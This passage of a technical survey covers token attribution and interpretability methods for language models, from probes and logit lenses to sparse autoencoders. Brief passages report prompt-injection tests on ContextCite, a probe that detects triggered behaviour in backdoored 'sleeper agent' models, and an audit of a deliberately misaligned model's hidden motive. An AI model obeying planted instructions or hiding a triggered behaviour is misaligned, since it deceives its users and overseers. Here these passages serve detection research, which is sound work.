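Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for systematic causes of disagreement. They created texts of 20 tokens in random order, such as strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained ten versions each of BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 of these texts. Because the labels were random, the models had nothing to learn and performed at chance level. They then recorded which token each of six methods scored highest in 1,000 test texts. Without bias, each position should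 score highest in about 5% of texts.

On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position, while Integrated Gradients treated positions more evenly but scored full stops higher than commas. Every combination of model, method and dataset showed patterns too consistent to be noise. Models with a strong position bias had a weaker token bias, and vice versa. The newer model was no less biased overall. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, both here and on real sentences about causes and effects.

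These biases may not all come from the scoring methods. A model trained on random labels may react most to the first token, in which case a method that highlights this token is right. Kamp and colleagues accept that their comparison with an even spread mixes the model's bias with the method's. They point out that different methods give different results for the same trained model, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. This doesn't show which method is at fault, but it gives users a reason to check how often a method highlights the first token in general before interpreting a single case.

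### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that better testing can't remove. It applies to attribution methods that satisfy the completeness axiom and are also linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have got from its own function alone. Surveys sometimes describe the theorem too broadly, as a proof that no attribution method can have a few intuitive properties at once.

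The user in the theorem wants to know how the output changes when one input moves a little, by at most $\delta$, from its present value. There are two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range of interest.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

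Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has that behaviour and gives the input that score. A user therefore can't infer from the score how the model behaves near the input.

Two models with one input each show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires the input's score to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ in both models, yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

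Formally, suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two behaviours. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss does equally well, since it gives 0.5 for both. Unless the user knows more about the model, this rules out two common readings of such scores. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the input increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that relied on the second reading to decide which entry criteria didn't affect patients' survival.

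A worst case over all possible models may not reflect the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied specific models. For a very simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with random $a$, they proved that the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text, and checked the conclusions drawn from the scores by changing the inputs directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

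Despite the theorem, complete and linear methods are reliable when the model is linear. Gradients, which are not complete, correctly show whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, and they distinguish model A from model B. Scores also keep their original meaning as shares of a total.

A user can also skip the scores and query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that $n$ runs at random points never raise a false alarm about an input the model ignores, and detect a real effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

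$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $L$ limits how steep the model can be. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs find the effect of one input 92% of the time. The cost rises steeply with the number of inputs that may change together, to about 20,000 runs for ten.

Some of these questions are easier to answer for text. A user who wants to know what happens without the word "capital" can delete it and run the model once, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to inputs with a limited set of values, provided there are more than a few. Questions about several words at a time are harder. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated, and that scores for groups of inputs can succeed there. If "not good" is treated as one group, its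 score is −1, which is exactly how much the output would change if the phrase were deleted. It is then difficult to decide which words belong together.

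## Attribution for generated text, 2022 to 2026

Researchers adapting token attribution from classifiers to models that generate whole answers had to decide which number to explain and how to treat the tokens the model had already generated. Many also wanted methods for models available only through an online service, without access to weights or gradients.

### Why this word rather than that one

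Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that ordinary attribution scores for such predictions often highlight the last word of the prompt, here "from". This is reasonable because the verb after "from" must end in "-ing", but it doesn't show why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking", which would also fit. The logit of "barking" combines evidence about grammar with evidence about meaning.

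Yin and Neubig's answer was to explain the gap between two logits, one for the target token $y$ and one for an alternative $f$, which they call the foil. For erasure, the score of token $i$ becomes

$$s_i = \big[z_y(x) - z_f(x)\big] - \big[z_y(x_{\text{without } i}) - z_f(x_{\text{without } i})\big].$$

Suppose erasing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each. Then "from" scores 5 when the target is "barking" alone and 0 when the target is "barking" rather than "crying". If erasing "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 3 and that of "crying" by 0.5, "dog" gets a contrastive score of 2.5. The gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "dog" has made "barking" about 12 times as likely relative to "crying". Gradient methods need even less work, since one backward pass gives the gradient of the gap.

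In Yin and Neubig's example, the word "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking". A single prediction therefore has a separate contrastive explanation for each foil (the alternative word it is compared with), and the user has to choose which foil to use.

They tested the method on 12 kinds of grammatical choice, such as whether "themselves" or "herself" follows "Many teenagers were helping". In each sentence, they used a rule to identify the word that should determine the choice. Contrastive scores generally ranked this word higher than ordinary scores did, on both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. The gap tended to be larger when the word was further from the prediction. Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random ones.

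They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. The contrastive versions helped more than the ordinary ones, but no heat map raised accuracy by much more than four percentage points.

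### When the answer becomes part of the input

The usual target for a whole answer is its log-probability. Suppose a user asks which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model replies "The state is Texas, so the capital is Austin." When the model predicts "Austin", its input includes the "Texas" it has just written. An attribution method can now give "Texas" a score, which was impossible when the model answered with one word.

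"Dallas" may then seem to matter little for "Austin". Suppose the model gives "Texas" a probability of 0.9 with "Dallas" in the question and 0.1 without it. Once "Texas" is in the answer, "Austin" has a probability of 0.95 with "Dallas" in the question and 0.90 without it. The leave-one-out score of "Dallas" is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for "Texas" but only $\ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05$ for "Austin". If these are the only tokens affected, the scores add up to 2.25 for the whole answer. A user who looks only at the scores for "Austin" will miss that "Dallas" also affected it by making "Texas" more likely.

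A full set of scores is also large. With nine prompt tokens and an answer of 200 tokens, each answer token needs a score for every prompt token and every earlier answer token, which makes 21,700 scores. Adding up each prompt token's scores over the whole answer leaves nine totals, but hides which part of the answer each prompt token affected. A compromise is to score one sentence of the answer at a time, holding the sentences before it fixed.

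The log-probability of an answer depends on its exact wording. If removing a word makes the model more likely to write "Austin is the capital" than "the capital is Austin", the log-probability of the original answer falls even though the meaning hasn't changed. Some methods avoid this by letting the model write a new answer and measuring how similar it is to the old one. Their results then depend on the similarity measure, which may score "Austin" and "Houston" as quite similar.

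### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combined attention, curvature and masking in one score for left-to-right models. The paper appeared at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The score of token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.5.

$M_i$ acts as a gate. It follows attention from the token to the position that makes the prediction, much as attention rollout does, and weights each path by the size of the token's value vector. The gate values sum to one across all tokens, and a token with no path to the prediction gets a value of zero.

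$S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, it would have more than four trillion entries, so HETA estimates the part it needs by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors.

$I_i$ comes from masking the token and comparing the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

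$$I_i = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{masked}}(v)},$$

which is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise.

Pramanik and colleagues added the curvature term because a gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the input would affect the output. The term helps at a peak, such as $f(x) = 1 - (x-1)^2$ at $x = 1$, where the gradient is 0 but the second derivative is −2, and moving $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Curvature doesn't help in flat regions, including the example Pramanik and colleagues give, $\log(1 + e^x)$ for very negative $x$, because the gradient and the second derivative there are both about $e^x$, which is close to zero.

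The curvature term also misses most interactions between tokens. In the main formula, it covers only how a token's gradient changes with that token's own embedding. For $f = x_1 x_2$, where neither input has any effect if the other is zero, this quantity is zero for both. (A definition in the appendix does include the missing entries, but the published algorithm doesn't.)

HETA's scores are never negative, so they can't show that a token made the answer less likely. The gate and the masking term don't depend on which token the model chose, so only the curvature term would differ between an explanation of "Austin" and one of "Houston".

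The main experiments used four models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-70B. One dataset, LongRA, tests whether a model can link related words across a distracting sentence, for example by completing a story about landing in Japan and staying in the capital with "Tokyo". These are results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on LongRA (higher is better):

| Method | Soft-NC | Deletion | Insertion |
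|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

HETA scores five times as high as the best competitor on Soft-NC, the soft version of comprehensiveness, but it barely leads on the older deletion test. A method called GiLOT reached 0.59 on the deletion test, and the standard deviations were as high as 0.04.

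Other numbers are hard to interpret. Some of the paper's Soft-NS scores are negative and others are above 2, but Huang and Chan's formula allows only values from 0 to 1, so the scale must be different. For another test, Pramanik and colleagues joined a story passage to a science passage that answers a question. They subtracted the story's share of the total score from the share that fell on the relevant science words. The difference can't exceed 1, but they report values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA. They describe the result as agreement with human annotations, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the relevant words. Two human experts labelled a sample of 200, and by their labels 93% of the words the models chose were correct.

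An intervention test gives HETA better support. For each top-ranked token, Pramanik and colleagues replaced its contribution inside the model with one from a reference run and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. On GPT-J, the correlation between the ranking and these effects was 0.78 for HETA, 0.53 for HETA without the gate, and 0.41 for gradients. The gate appears to improve the ranking, but the evidence that HETA has a large overall lead is much weaker.

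HETA took 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens on GPT-J. This is surprisingly fast, since masking each token in turn requires 512 runs per example. A faster approximation of the Hessian cut the time to 330 seconds and lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.59.

### Trying every possible word

Masking and deletion produce text that a left-to-right model has rarely seen. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids this by averaging over all the words that could have stood in the same place. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the response and $w$ runs over the vocabulary, the score is

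$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_w p(w \mid \text{rest of } x)\; p(r \mid x \text{ with } w \text{ at } i)}.$$

Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8 in the Dallas prompt and that, given the other words, the city could have been Dallas (20%), Houston (20%), Chicago (30%) or Miami (30%). The probability of "Austin" is also 0.8 with Houston, but it is 0 with Chicago or Miami. The average probability is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, so "Dallas" scores $\ln(0.8/0.32) = 0.92$. If Dallas were the only Texan city on the list, its score would be higher.

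A left-to-right model doesn't directly provide the probability of a word $w$ given what comes after it, so the method computes it with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of $w$ given the earlier words by the probability of the later words given $w$, then rescales the results to add up to one.

If the rest of the prompt makes a token almost certain, that token's score is close to zero, even if deleting it would ruin the answer, because the average then consists almost entirely of the original prompt. A negative score means that other words would, on average, have made the response more likely. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a rambling answer to a prompt that began with the label "Passage", which the model splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and its preferred replacement was "entence", apparently from "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence"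 produced a more coherent answer, and so did "Passentence", the result of replacing only "age".

The method needs no gradients, but it does need log-probabilities for text that the user supplies, which few online services provide. It also takes a great deal of computation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so scoring eight tokens takes about 400,000 runs. The paper suggests trying only the most likely replacements, which would require far fewer runs. On the paper's few test prompts, the scores were usually better than those of five other methods or close to them.

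### Models that fill in text over several steps

The most common kind of diffusion language model starts with an answer made up entirely of mask tokens and replaces some of them at each step, rather than generating text from left to right. Every position has access to every other. An explanation can therefore show when a prompt token mattered as well as how much.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapted Integrated Gradients to these models. Their method, DLIG, has four steps:

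1. Choose a layer and a step $t$ of the generation process.
2. Record the layer's activations $a$ with the prompt present and $a'$ with the prompt masked, keeping the partly written answer the same.
3. Take as the target $F_t$ the total log-probability of the answer tokens that the model has settled on so far, or of a fixed answer.
4. Apply Integrated Gradients to $F_t$, with $a'$ as the baseline and $a$ as the input, and add up the entries at each position.

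The baseline is more natural here than in a chatbot, since the model was trained to handle masks. The scores of all positions add up to the change in $F_t$ that the prompt causes, but this total includes the positions in the answer. Beyond the first layers, a prompt position also holds information from other tokens, so a high score at "Dallas" in layer 12 isn't necessarily due to the word itself.

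Aswal and Hudelot used DLIG to test guesses about DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model. After further training to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the model was heavily biased towards "Yes". It got 90.8% of the matching pairs right but only 36.4% of the others. The DLIG scores for "Yes" and "No" answers both centred just above layer 7 of 24, which did not support the idea that the two answers drew on the prompt at different depths.

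In a second task, the model had to follow a chain of made-up facts, such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus", to choose between two answers. The facts on the correct chain received much more of the positive score than expected by chance, and about equally so in the 286 questions the model got right and the 69 where it chose the wrong answer. Aswal and Hudelot concluded that the model finds the right facts and then misuses them. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the scores measure sensitivity to the prompt. They recommend confirming such findings by intervening on the model.

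They also looked at stories with a missing sentence. In the first steps, how much the model relied on the surrounding text had no relation to the quality of the sentence it wrote, but a relation appeared later. Each score in these experiments used 12 points along the path, while the detailed check that the scores add up used up to 1,000.

### Replacing words from outside the model

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, designed a method that needs only the model's probabilities for the next token. It starts from random scores and repeats these steps:

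1. Pick 30% of the input tokens at random.
2. Replace them with tokens that RoBERTa, a smaller model trained to fill in masked words, predicts for those places.
3. Measure $\Delta p$, the fall in the probability of the target token.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the scores of the rest if the probability fell, and do the opposite if it rose.

The size of each adjustment is the logit of $(\Delta p + 1)/2$. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, $\Delta p$ is 0.6, so the replaced tokens gain $\ln 4 = 1.39$ and the others lose the same amount. An unimportant token that RoBERTa happens to replace along with "Dallas" also gains 1.39, but these chance gains should average out over many rounds. The process stops when the target stays among the model's top three predictions even after RoBERTa replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. For GPT-2, this took about 240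 rounds on average.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and found it consistently more faithful. But they measured faithfulness with soft masking, which Huang and Chan later corrected, and ReAGent did poorly under the corrected version.

TokenSHAP, from 2024, needs even less access, because it uses only the text of the answer. Exact Shapley values for 20 tokens would take 1,048,576 evaluations, so TokenSHAP runs the model once without each token and then on a random sample of other combinations. It measures how similar each new answer is to the original, and a token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent. With more than two tokens, this difference generally isn't the Shapley value, even if the sample includes every combination, because Shapley values weight combinations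 differently depending on their size.

The proofs about Shapley values assume that each combination of tokens has one fixed score, but a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. llmSHAP, published in 2025, found that which guarantees still hold depends on the implementation. If the software generates a fresh answer whenever it needs a combination's score, the token scores may no longer add up to the total. If it stores one answer per combination and reuses it, they do add up, but a token with no influence can still get a non-zero score because the stored answers with and without it differ by chance.

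Using log-probabilities for a fixed answer removes most of this randomness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that the same prompt can still give slightly different log-probabilities on a graphics processor, because the order of the arithmetic affects rounding.

### ContextCite and longer inputs

A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents may have thousands of tokens in its prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores whole sentences, called sources. The method resembles LIME. It removes random sets of sentences, with every set equally likely, and records the probability $p$ that the model would still give its original answer. It then fits a linear model to the logit of $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

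Suppose the question is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the answer is "Austin" and the prompt contains four sentences:

1. Dallas is a city in Texas.
2. The capital of Texas is Austin.
3. Dallas has a large airport.
4. Many people in Dallas work in finance.

Imagine that sentences 3 and 4 have no effect, and that the model behaves like this:

| Sentences kept from 1 and 2 | Probability of "Austin" | Logit-scaled | Linear model |
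|---|---|---|---|
| both | 98% | 4 | 3 |
| only 2 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| only 1 | 12% | −2 | −1 |
| neither | 12% | −2 | −3 |

With four sentences, there are only 16 versions of the prompt, so ContextCite could try them all. The average logit-scaled probability is 1 with sentence 1 and −1 without it, so its score is 2. For sentence 2, the averages are 2 and −2, so its score is 4. Sentences 3 and 4 score 0. The linear model is therefore $-3 + 2v_1 + 4v_2$, where $v_i$ is 1 if the prompt includes sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

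*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out, but the two methods can give different scores. Leave-one-out removes each sentence only from the full prompt, so here it gives sentence 1 a score of $4 - 0 = 4$ and sentence 2 a score of $4 - (-2) = 6$. ContextCite averages over prompts in which other sentences are missing too.

Real prompts have too many combinations of sentences to try them all, but a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore fit the linear model with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the size of coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would take 98 runs for that prompt, and an average of 166 and up to 872 for the Wikipedia articles in one of their datasets.

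Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a text-similarity measure, and more runs, up to 256, could improve it further. Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

One of their two measures is how well the scores predict the order of the answer's probabilities when random sentences are missing. A method can do well on this measure even if it gets the sizes wrong. In the Dallas example, the linear model is off by 1 in every row of the table, but its rank correlation with the real values is 0.95.

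They also hid instructions in documents to change the model's answer and checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. They reported a success rate of more than 95%, but the detailed results were 90% for 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% for 22 computer-generated ones, and 99% for 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. At least one of the failures may not have been a mistake. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was absent.

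Other methods narrow the search in stages. MExGen, also from 2024, first scores large units such as sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. In a document of 50 sentences with 20 words each, removing every word in turn takes 1,000 runs, while removing each sentence and then each word of the top two sentences takes 90. If two sentences contain the same fact, both may score too low to reach the second stage. MExGen can calculate scores from probabilities or, if the service returns only text, from how similar the answers are before and after a removal.

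*AttriBoT* speeds up leave-one-out in a similar way and can also replace the model under study with a smaller one. The scores became less faithful to the original model's as the substitute got smaller.

Sentence scores are too coarse for a user who wants to know where one number or name came from. TokenShapley, published in 2025, stores a representation of each position in the source text along with the token that follows it. It then looks for stored positions that resemble the one where the model wrote the number or name, and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among them. It was reported to be 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier methods on four benchmarks. It needs the model's internal representations, so it doesn't suit a service that returns only text. It also measures resemblance between positions instead of removing anything from the prompt.

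### Interactions between inputs

The linear model in the Dallas example fails because sentence 1 is useful only alongside sentence 2. Adding one term for the pair gives an exact fit:

$$-2 + 2v_2 + 4v_1v_2.$$

Sentence 1 now has no score of its own, and the pair scores 4.

Finding the right pairs is difficult. A prompt of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 groups of three, and methods that try every combination can handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX, from 2025, scales to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It chooses which inputs to remove using a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, so it can identify the important groups from the results without testing each one. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

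SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX, a later version, needs about a tenth as many because it relies on a pattern observed in language models: when a large group of inputs interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output when inputs are missing, then extracts the interactions from the trees. The Dallas example only partly fits this pattern, because the pair has a large effect and sentence 2 has one of its own, but sentence 1 does not.

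The cost of an explanation varies enormously between methods:

| Method | What it needs from the model | Runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | weights | one per token, plus the curvature estimates |
| Probabilistic attribution | log-probabilities of supplied text | prompt tokens × vocabulary size |
| ReAGent | probabilities of the next token | about 240 rounds for GPT-2 |
| TokenSHAP | text | one per token, plus a random sample |
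| ContextCite | probability of the answer | 32 to 256 |
| MExGen | probabilities or text | roughly in proportion to the units scored |
| SPEX | a number for each output | tens of thousands |
| ProxySPEX | a number for each output | about a tenth of SPEX |

### Software

Free software libraries have made many of these methods easier to use. Captum, which began as a general attribution library, now supports generated text. Inseq computes and displays scores for each generated token and lets researchers run several methods on the same model and answer. Interpreto combines token attribution with explanations based on concepts in a model's activations.

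Support varies by model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* used Inseq to run the competing methods, but Inseq didn't support the OLMo models, and attempts to get ReAGent to work with Llama failed.

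## Reading a model's internal activations, 2016 to 2026

Since "Texas" is not in the Dallas prompt, researchers have to look for it in the model's activations. They have developed several ways to do this since 2016. Finding information in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it, so some of these methods come with separate tests of whether it does.

### Probes and control tasks

The oldest of these methods trains probes, small classifiers that read a property from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers, because they take measurements throughout a network without affecting it. A linear probe for layer $\ell$ computes

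$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

On the image classifier ResNet-50, a linear probe's error in predicting the image's label fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. The later layers put information from the pixels into a form that a linear classifier can use, but they can't add information about the image. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible the information is.

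A probe can also do well by memorising. If a probe is trained to name the state from each city's vector, and "Dallas" is among the training examples, it can learn to match the vector for "Dallas" with "Texas" even if the model encodes nothing about geography. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, a recurrent language model. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

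| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is slightly more accurate than the other probes, but it does almost as well on random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

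Researchers have since adapted control tasks to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work in a patching experiment, which copies an activation from one run into another. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded that of this control by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

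### Removing what a probe finds

Control tasks show whether a probe has found something in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information. If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe relies on, the edited activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

For $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, this gives $(0, 4)$. Since other directions may hold the same information, they trained a new probe on the edited activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did no better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

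BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal. It changed as follows:

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

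The probe correctly identified whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information from BERT's last layer didn't worsen its word predictions, so the prediction step didn't depend on it. Elazar and colleagues suggested that earlier layers might already have used it. Across the six properties they tested, they found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property worsened predictions.

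The result for grammatical roles is weaker than it looks, because removing them took 738 directions out of vectors with only 768 entries, which left BERT little to work with. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. With the original removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of them. They then tried two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE, which removed only one direction per label. The table shows BERT's accuracy after targeted removal, with the result for random directions in brackets.

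| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

BERT seems to use grammatical roles, but removing them lowers performance by 7 to 15 percentage points rather than the 87 in the original experiment. If removing a property has no effect, that is also only weak evidence that the model ignores it. As Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way.

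For some purposes, it is enough to know that a model's activations contain certain information, even if no one knows how the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Such a probe can work as a warning system. But a probe detects only the distinction it was trained on, and it doesn't show which words of the prompt the information came from.

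### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and it applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to an activation from a middle layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The logit lens gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. This can work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a vector partway through the model may already resemble the final one. On the Dallas prompt, the logit lens could show at which layer "Austin" becomes the top-ranked token and whether "Texas" ranks high before that, information that token attribution scores for the final answer don't contain.

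Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads "A B C A B" and should continue with "C". The lens might show "C" entering the top 20 at layer 6 and rising to first place by the last layer.

In early layers, the logit lens often produces nonsense because the activations are not yet in a format that the output matrix can decode. The tuned lens adds a learned conversion for each layer. But training makes each conversion match the model's final prediction, so it may show "Austin" where the layer represents "Texas". Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens. Neither lens tests whether later layers use the words it displays.

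### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own vocabulary of concepts instead of using the model's tokens. It is a small network that converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

In the classic version, training minimises

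$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many nonzero or large entries in $f$. Each entry of $f$ is a feature's strength, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction in the activations. Ideally, the activation at "Dallas" would break down into a few features such as "Texas" and "city".

The penalty also makes the SAE understate the strength of features and miss weak ones entirely. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, their true strengths are 3 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The total is lowest when the SAE gives them strengths of 2.8 and 0. Many newer SAEs drop this penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries instead.

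*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. People find out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most, but they can't do this for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write descriptions of the features and scores the quality of those descriptions.

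SAEs can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which neither token attribution nor a probe can do. But they may not divide an activation the way the model does. Barez and colleagues list several recurring problems. Some features never activate, several may duplicate each other, a broad concept may split into narrow ones, and retraining from a different random start can produce different features.

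Practical tests of SAEs in 2025 were also disappointing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, by Bricken and colleagues, in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agent succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents that gave the model its motive, but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that in such cases an SAE may be little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating training data.

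These results show that simpler methods can work better than SAEs when the user already knows what to look for, and that an SAE can miss a concept that is rare in its own training data. They don't show that SAE features are meaningless.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to the model's own vocabulary with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how a small change to each number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change each number in the final layer at a position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, over positions, and over the present and all later positions:

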